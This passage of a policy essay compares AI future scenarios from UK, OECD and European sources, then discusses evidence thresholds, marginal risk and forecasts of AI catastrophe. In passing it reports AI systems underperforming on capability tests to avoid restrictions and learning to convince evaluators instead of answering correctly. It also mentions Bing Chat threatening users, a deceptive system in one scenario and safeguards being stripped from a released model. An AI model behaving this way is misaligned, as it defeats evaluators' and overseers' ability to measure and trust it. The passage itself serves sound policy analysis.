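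A similar problem affects the office's key findings, which it presents as themes that recur across most or all of the scenarios. The first finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The office has separate evidence for this, but the five scenarios can't add to it, because the capability scale starts above the present level and AI would therefore improve in any scenario built on it.

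### When authors say what they cut

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method on a larger scale and was more open about its omissions. Its researchers listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. They then looked for pairs and triplets of outcomes to eliminate, for quite different reasons.

They cut some combinations because the definitions clashed. For example, one developer can hardly be a year ahead of all its competitors if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, unless countries have pooled their efforts. They also ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China in a world where AI has not greatly sped up AI research, because they thought governments would not treat AI as such a high priority without that acceleration. This political judgement, which a reader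 could reject, removes a quarter of the 512 combinations.

The researchers also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy and they wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The scenarios therefore can't show whether releasing powerful models openly always ends in disaster, though a reader who hasn't seen that explanation could easily conclude that it does.

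The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They vary mainly in whether AI progress is gradual or fast and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, progress hits technical limits, and the two endings depend on whether a last, huge training run succeeds. If it disappoints, investment dries up, but AI becomes a useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, rivals copy the breakthrough and one of them releases a powerful model. A research collective breaks the model's safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of attacks that disrupts retailers and local governments.

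The centre's nine core factors leave out job losses, which its researchers classed as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. British officials later gave labour displacement its own axis. Both choices are defensible, but the British set better shows that equally capable AI could have very different effects on jobs.

### What happens to everyday harms

None of the six axes in the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios directly measures harm to society. The office lists this among the scenarios' limitations and suggests that policymakers develop subjects such as loneliness, inequality and job quality themselves. It discusses social effects in the text on adoption and labour displacement.

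Several harms of this kind require no breakthrough in AI, and some appear at both ends of the set. In Slow Burn, the least disruptive scenario, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. In Take-Off, at the other end, many prefer AI companions to human friends, and their wellbeing suffers. Synthetic media routinely spreads false stories about major events in Slow Burn, and AI-generated content has caused several international incidents in Open Frontier. In Augmented Growth, many workers can't do their jobs properly when AI systems fail.

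Someone who compared only the scores would think Slow Burn was close to harmless. It gets 4 out of 5 for security, mainly because defences generally keep up with attacks, but synthetic media has significantly undermined trust in information and hostile states have used AI agents to persuade voters before elections.

The five narratives also never mention fraud, child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images by name, although these present-day harms appear in the office's annex of evidence. The office warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, and that each scenario focuses on the most pressing issues in that future. But a reader who has only the narratives could conclude that sexual deepfakes will no longer matter by 2030.

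The 2023 edition handled this better. Before describing its critical uncertainties, the Government Office for Science listed a few changes that it considered fairly certain and asked readers to assume them in every scenario. One was that AI was already worsening harms such as disinformation and deception, and would probably continue to do so. These harms belong on that list because they are documented and policymakers should expect them whichever future arrives. But readers who turn straight to a scenario won't see the list, so each narrative would need a line referring to it.

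The Centre for Future Generations set its thresholds so high that everyday harms barely count. It classes misuse as large-scale only if it causes more than a million deaths, does over 100 billion in economic damage or shifts an election result by more than 3%. Widespread sexual deepfakes in schools would not change the value of that factor. Its researchers acknowledge that they deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption, though some still appears in the stories, such as the increasingly addictive AI companions in Plateau.

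The British scenarios also assume no policy response from the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. The worst outcomes therefore partly describe what might happen if Britain did nothing, which the 2023 report called implausible. This assumption is also hard to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes intelligence allies, including Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards, and it is difficult to see how Britain could have agreed to them without a policy.

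### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios for the OECD around one question: how capable will the best AI systems be in 2030? For each scenario, they describe what the systems can do and how progress got there, give arguments for and against its plausibility, and give an example of another technology that developed in a similar way.

The scenarios also include rough estimates of the longest tasks that AI could complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. These estimates extend the trend in evidence available up to October 2025. If progress stalls, the task length doubles once and then stays there. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the third scenario, the doubling time stays the same, and in the fourth, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last.

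| Scenario | Historical analogue | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 | 4 hours | AI as a narrow tool; simple AI agents |
| Progress slows | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s | 2 days | Simple robots; socially limited AI |
| Progress continues | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades | 24 days | Forgetful AI; digital-only AI |
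| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved at a growing rate from 2000 to 2020 | More than a month | Artificial general intelligence; superintelligence |

The analogues help readers picture each path and show that real technologies have followed all four, but they can't show which one AI will follow. For example, aircraft stopped getting faster because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and the experts disagree about whether AI faces any comparable barrier.

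The eight variants deal with a different uncertainty, the balance among AI's abilities. In the main scenarios, these abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another, so robots continue to lag behind chatbots. In one variant, forgetful AI can reason and create well but can't learn much on the job. In another, digital-only AI remains poor at anything physical. The variants add more possibilities with little extra text, because each needs only a paragraph and a row of scores on the OECD's nine measures of ability, where 5 is roughly human level.

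Superintelligence appears only as the last variant, with scores above 5 for every ability except the two physical ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe both variants of the fourth scenario as speculative. The placement fits the views of the experts they consulted, who mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, although some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible. It also confines the development behind the gravest warnings about AI to a single box near the end, which a busy official could miss even after reading all four main scenarios.

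A more important limitation is that the scenarios describe AI's abilities and leave readers to infer the harms, which is easy to get wrong. If progress stalls, for instance, companies will still adopt AI and build products with it, so fraud and sexual deepfakes could keep growing.

Loss of control is also hard to infer from ability alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reprints the OECD's scenarios, and members of its writing team, including Prunkl, contributed to the OECD's work. The scenarios directly address only capability, one of the safety report's three conditions for loss of control. In the third scenario, AI agents no longer lose track of long tasks and can carry out month-long projects with little supervision, which would remove one obstacle to losing control. The scenarios cover much less about whether such agents would be misaligned or what access people would give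 them, so a report that uses them to discuss catastrophe has to address both itself.

At the low end of the range, the OECD treats a plateau at about the level of 2025 as plausible, while the British office has no such scenario. An official who used only the British set would never test how a plan, such as one that counts on AI to cut costs, would fare if AI stopped improving.

### Trade-offs in designing a set

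The number of scenarios is a compromise between coverage and what people will read. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming readers. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote a single detailed story, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. A single story can explore one path closely but gives readers nothing to compare it with. Branching is a good middle way. The centre's paired endings share a beginning, so readers need to learn only one story to see two outcomes, and they can identify the event that separates them. The British pairs do something similar with scores. If there is room for only five or six scenarios, pairs that differ in one important respect are probably better than five scenarios that differ in everything.

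Extreme scenarios help planners find where a plan breaks, even if they are unlikely, but they are much less useful for dividing a budget. That depends on how likely each future is, which all three groups chose not to estimate. The Government Office for Science wanted its 2023 scenarios to be both plausible and "stretching", and it counted a scenario as plausible if the experts generally felt it could happen, which is a low bar. The office also has a separate exercise for sudden shocks, in which officials ask what they would do if, say, the checks they rely on to approve AI systems turned out not to work. That exercise can cover rare events without giving them a whole scenario.

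Whether a set should be balanced is more contentious. In 2023 the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures, because the scenarios assumed no government action and most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would require some. It then showed the set to 32 members of the public in workshops, where facilitators repeatedly explained that the scenarios focused on risks by design. Participants still found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, and the office thinks the design probably contributed. The design can't be the whole explanation, because participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenarios. They preferred the scenario in which AI disappoints. One participant said that in it "society is still here, and jobs are still here". No comparison group saw a more balanced set, so the workshops can't show how much difference the selection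 made.

For 2026 the office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture. The addition makes the set more useful to anyone who wants to know what success might look like, and less likely to leave readers thinking that disaster is inevitable. But if most plausible futures without new policies are bad, a set with equal numbers of good and bad scenarios would be falsely reassuring. An author who adds a scenario for balance should say so, as the office did, because otherwise readers may take the proportions of good and bad scenarios as a rough estimate of the odds.

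The sets also have less independent support than their number suggests. Hobbs and Ó hÉigeartaigh each advised on both the British update and the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. The centre was already using morphological analysis when the British government's 2023 set came out, and took that set as further support for its choice of method. The shared focus of all three sets, which are organised largely around how fast AI improves, is therefore not surprising.

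The last choice is whether to build one set for the whole government or a separate set for each department. A shared set stops ministries from planning for incompatible futures. Staff from 13 departments and agencies took part in the British workshops. But a shared set is also vaguer, so the Government Office for Science encourages departments to work out the details for their own areas.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to hospitals by assuming that AI would be highly capable and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It interviewed people such as clinicians and regulators to check that its versions were credible, and compared the effects on patients, staff and equity across all three. This approach is sensible, but the department also changed what security means. In the original set, security concerns whether AI stays under control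 and how well malicious actors can exploit it. The department used the term for whether rules can manage risk without making Britain less competitive, so two departments could agree that a future is secure and mean different things.

By dropping Slow Burn, the department also lost the scenario in which young people turn to AI companions for therapy even though AI has improved relatively little. Of the three scenarios it kept, only Take-Off mentions AI companions, alongside a deceptive system that exceeds human experts. Unless officials add that example back, a mental health problem that could arise with quite ordinary AI will seem to belong to a remote and extreme future.

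## How much evidence should a report require before it includes a catastrophe?

A report should require some evidence for a catastrophe before including it, but not proof that it will happen, because nobody can prove that in advance. If the report required no evidence, it would have to include every disaster that anyone can imagine. How much evidence to require depends on the science and on how much harm would come from leaving out a real risk or including a false one.

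### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the loss, either by making the disaster less likely or by limiting the damage. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth taking when this is more than C. The probability therefore has to satisfy

p > C/(rL)

For example, a precaution might cost $1 billion and halve a $1 trillion loss. The threshold probability is then $1 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.2%. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% should pay for the precaution, even though it would think the disaster very unlikely.

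A 0.2% threshold may seem low to someone used to scientific standards of proof. Researchers conventionally accept a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, objected that this convention suits policy badly because it stays the same however harmful a mistake would be. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 5% is the rate of false alarms researchers tolerate when there is no real effect and the 0.2% is the chance of the disaster itself. A study can therefore miss the 5% standard and still leave the chance of disaster well above 0.2%.

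A cheap precaution doesn't always have a low threshold. A $10 million monitoring programme that removed only 0.5% of the loss would also need a probability of 0.2%. r can be as hard to estimate as p, especially for loss of control, where nobody knows how well safeguards would work against a system far more capable than today's. If the $1 billion precaution removed 5% of the loss instead of half, the threshold would rise to 2%.

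### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a $1 trillion loss the same way whether the world recovers in ten years or never does. For human extinction, nobody can put a sensible figure on L, and the threshold shrinks towards zero as L grows. Irreversibility can also count against the precaution, since a government may find a bad rule hard to repeal, which is one half of the evidence dilemma.

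The calculation also ignores who bears the costs and who receives the benefits. Suppose one company had to pay the whole $1 billion but could lose at most its own value, $50 billion, in the disaster. Its threshold would be 4%, 20 times society's. If the probability of disaster fell between the two thresholds, the company would have a financial reason to ask for more evidence, while the public would want it to act.

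Precautions can do harm as well as cost money. If the $1 billion measure also delayed medical research worth $4 billion, the threshold would rise to 1%. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong form of that principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argued that every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. With AI-enabled hacking, for example, Bengio and colleagues note that defensive and offensive tools are built with many of the same methods, so broad restrictions could weaken the defenders. But Sunstein accepted in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

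Finally, the formula compares acting now with never acting, when a government can often wait and learn. Suppose a government puts the chance of disaster at 0.4%, and paying $1 billion for a precaution now would save $2 billion on average, for a net gain of $1 billion. If a $10 million study could settle within a year whether the danger was real, the government could wait and pay for the precaution only if it was. Its average gain would be almost $2 billion, because it would very probably never need the precaution. But waiting works only if the government can still act after the study. If a real danger had about an even chance of striking before then, waiting would lose its advantage.

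### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) expanded on an argument from his letter to *Nature* the same year. He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argued that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the doomsday as confidently as such a large risk requires, though he did not claim that it was coming.

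Price puts the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to set a catastrophe aside, because missing a real one would be much worse than a false alarm. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks for the same reason. Criminal courts also set the burden of proof according to which error is worse, so they let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and recommended delaying the launch. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100.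 To justify a delay, the Thiokol engineers didn't need to prove that the shuttle would explode. Their case was easier than AI, though, because they had designed the part they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, and waiting for warmer weather would have cost far less than a long halt in AI development.

Price also suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This limit is hard to apply to AI because the equivalent of a flight could be one model release, a year of use or the whole technology.

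One objection to a low bar is that it admits any disaster, as long as it is big enough. Suppose someone warns that a chatbot will one day write a sentence that kills everyone who reads it. With eight billion lives at stake, even an absurdly small probability seems enough to require action. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price considers the objection reasonable, but replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

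These replies deal with the deadly sentence, because no expert takes it seriously. But they also change the principle. A risk can no longer qualify on size alone, since credible people must also take it seriously, and that is harder to judge when experts disagree. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, but he is sceptical of those who dismiss the risk without asking how sure they would need to be. That scepticism is fair when deciding what to investigate, but it would bias an estimate of how likely the risk is.

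By Sunstein's argument, anyone who can imagine a chatbot writing a deadly sentence can also imagine one finding the cure for a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. Without evidence for either story, the imagined harm and benefit offset each other. A report could therefore also require its writers to set out the steps by which a catastrophe would happen and the evidence on each. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control meet this requirement, but the deadly sentence doesn't because there is no evidence for even its first step.

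The evidence a report requires should also depend on what happens once a risk is included, because assessing a risk costs far less than acting on it. Suppose experts put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, which is too low to justify the $1 billion precaution. They might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the true probability is 1% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is practically zero. If a $1 million assessment could settle which is true, the government would buy the precaution only if the probability turned out to be 1%. It would gain $4 billion in that case, or about $400 million on average. A risk can therefore belong in a report before it justifies an expensive policy.

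### Marginal risk

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues instead recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technologies already pose. For example, a model that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if a search engine finds the same explanation just as easily. This test keeps writers from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it. It can also direct them to better remedies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help stop attackers whether or not they used AI.

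How large a marginal risk seems depends on whether it is expressed in relative or absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The answer also depends on the baseline for measuring added risk, which may or may not include the AI systems already in use. If companies can count their competitors' models in the baseline, each can excuse a dangerous release by pointing to the others. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, and total risk could rise without anyone noticing. Suppose ten models in a row each add 10% to the risk left by the one before. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the total risk to about 2.6 times its starting level.

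A risk with no precedent has no ordinary baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies and case studies, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such starting point. People can treat the baseline as zero, which makes the whole risk marginal so that the test changes nothing, or they can require a measured difference from a known baseline, which means loss of control can never qualify, however dangerous it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* avoids the problem by recommending the test for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than new ones, such as an AI system going rogue.

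Bommasani and colleagues don't use marginal risk to exclude unprecedented harms. They argue that policy can draw on prediction as well as observed harm, and point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. The example shows that observation isn't always necessary, but predictions of loss of control can't meet the same standard. Physicists had measured fission in the laboratory before anyone built a bomb, and could calculate roughly what one would do. No comparable theory predicts how an AI system far more capable than people would behave. But Bommasani and colleagues also come close to Price's position. They are uncertain whether the people most worried about extreme risks are right, but say that if so, the consequences of inaction now are extremely serious.

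### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Politicians and investors have cited a lack of evidence to argue against regulating AI. Governor Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get.

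One of their reasons is that the available evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft worked on fixing the problem but had little incentive to publish a report on what had gone wrong, and never did. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler associations are harder to detect. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety, since *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that killed its crew.

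A high standard of evidence can also exclude present-day harms from a report. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called action on it a solution in search of a problem. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, list bias among the harms with clear and established evidence.

Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". But the tobacco case is a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for acting without evidence. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own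 research confirmed the harm while they publicly cast doubt on it. Much of the evidence about loss of control doesn't exist yet. The warnings about smoking also proved right, and a fair test would include some false alarms.

Casper and colleagues propose policies that fit this narrower lesson well. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. These measures have a low C in the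 formula, and much of their value comes from learning whether a precaution with a higher C is necessary.

One article that Casper and colleagues criticized, published in 2024 by Bommasani and 16 others, said that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues noted that five of its authors had industry affiliations the article did not disclose. Readers should know about these ties, but these ties don't show that the argument was wrong. The two sides also disagree less than the dispute suggests, because the article set that standard only for policies that are hard to undo.

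The 2025 California report narrowed the gap further, since its policies for generating evidence also include whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues suggested starting with a narrow definition of which harmful events to report, so that important cases don't get lost among trivial ones, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. They warned that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. Like existing incident counts, such a system would reveal little about catastrophes, apart from near misses.

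Casper and Bommasani both joined the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The group was not recommending policies, so its members could agree on what the evidence showed without settling how much evidence would justify a costly restriction.

### What counts as evidence about the future

For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Modelling, which shows what follows from a set of assumptions, can work well. Bommasani and colleagues cite global warming projections by ExxonMobil's researchers that proved 63% to 83% accurate. But climate modellers can rely on well-tested physics, while anyone modelling an AI catastrophe has to guess how developers, attackers and governments will behave.

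Theory can explain why a dangerous behaviour might arise. For example, a system trained on an imperfect measure of what people want may learn to satisfy the measure instead. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened. Feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

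Laboratory studies show that a behaviour can occur under particular conditions, but those conditions can make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Telling a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" may produce behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions, so a low score may understate what a model can do.

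Even a careful experiment can seem to support opposite conclusions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

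The trial by Hong and colleagues leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices make viruses. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate ranged from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

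The opposite mistake would be to say that AI makes novices 40% more likely to build a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. But they made that estimate after the trial, by pooling all the tasks, and its range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants also worked on separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, while someone planning an attack would have to obtain the equipment and materials and put the steps together.

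Results also depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. This result and the laboratory trial's can both be true, because answering questions about cells and keeping cells alive are different tasks. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

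A fair summary of the trial would be that AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks, but that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, partly because AI has improved since. The trial's size is especially important to a government whose threshold for action is 0.2%, because a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the chance of a catastrophe is below that threshold.

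## Should scenarios come with probabilities?

A government can compare the chance of a disaster with its threshold for action only if someone estimates that chance. The OECD and the UK's Government Office for Science both declined to estimate how likely their scenarios were. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted for the OECD had little confidence that they could predict how fast AI would improve by 2030.

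The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes a little further by including forecasts on narrower questions, though it notes "little expert consensus" on which of the OECD's scenarios is most likely. Several of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting.

### A forecast of faster progress

One of these forecasts, from a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the institute, is about whether AI could make six years of progress in two. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need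 half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

The median estimate was 20% among eight experts in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning. METR warned that the sample was not representative and that participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The experts' median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth of their eight ranked answers, so recruiting one different person could have changed it noticeably.

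Participants also gave estimates assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. This is probably the study's most useful result for officials, because they can watch for AI reaching that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives only the 18% and attributes it to "forecasters", so a reader could wrongly conclude that the experts had lowered their estimate.

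The 20% also does not apply to the OECD's fourth scenario, in which progress accelerates. That scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, while the pilot's question was about a threefold jump in the growth of effective compute.

The two groups disagreed much more about consequences. The study asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

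### The case against extinction estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They considered three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate.

One basis for a probability is past experience. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

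Theory can sometimes make up for missing experience. Humanity has never faced an asteroid impact large enough to wipe it out, but astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable model exists.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction. They also argued that ordinary scoring can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. They calculated that it would take about 100 million forecasts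 to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events, which makes a small difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If both predicted the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, roughly 1,000 events would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Larger errors would take fewer events to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events that practically never happen, their forecasts imply about a 95% chance that at least one will occur, so seeing none would be evidence of exaggeration. Researchers could therefore detect exaggeration by collecting enough questions about rare events, but they would still have to show that skill on those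 questions carries over to AI extinction, which is the reference class problem again.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk isn't one. This argument is persuasive for severe restrictions, such as a ban on releasing powerful models openly. It matters much less for light requirements such as incident reporting, which officials can justify without any such estimate.

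They accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and they favour forecasts of economic effects and of performance on realistic tasks. But they object that extinction estimates are guesses, and that several pressures may push the guesses upwards. For example, people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also penalises forecasters infinitely for giving 0% to something that then happens, but only slightly for overestimating a rare risk.

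### The case for numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and expected restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. Hickman asked how large that increase would be, and what range of estimates their preferred policies had to cover.

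This is a fair criticism, because ranking two policies by their effect on a risk requires some view of how likely the risk is under each. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on those who want to restrict people's freedom, while Price, as described in the previous section, put it on those who want to dismiss the catastrophe. This disagreement is about what governments owe their citizens, so better forecasts would not settle it.

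Hickman also argued that probabilities show why people disagree. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand. A worried person who already expected the attack raises their estimate only from 10% to 10.2%.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This is an argument both for and against giving probabilities. Readers can find the mistake because the sceptic used numbers rather than a word like "negligible". But the mistake also shows how easy it is to produce precise-looking figures without checking them against each other.

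Hickman's strongest real-world example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While commentators contradicted each other, Metaculus's combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and about 70% by 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. The forecast gave officials one figure to follow as the evidence changed. But the question had a deadline about a year away, and forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy. An estimate of extinction by 2100 could not be scored if extinction happened, and it is based on far less evidence.

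Hickman hoped that people who kept being right about AI in the short run would earn more trust about its long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions with known answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so for now readers can't use it to decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

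The same results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

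How a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. In a survey quoted in titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because the researchers both added examples and changed the answer format, it isn't clear which had the larger effect, and specialists might be less easily swayed. Even so, no government should base a policy on an estimate that can change this much depending on how the question is asked.

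### How far apart are the experts?

The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

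More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed the institute's regular panel in May and June 2026. It asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave estimates for slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compared the experts' overall estimates with those of four leading AI models.

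| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute's published highlights give no superforecaster estimate for this catastrophe, so they don't show whether the gap from 2022 has narrowed. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave it 62%, and the public's median was 35%. Both specialist groups therefore expect AI to do serious damage, whatever they think about extinction.

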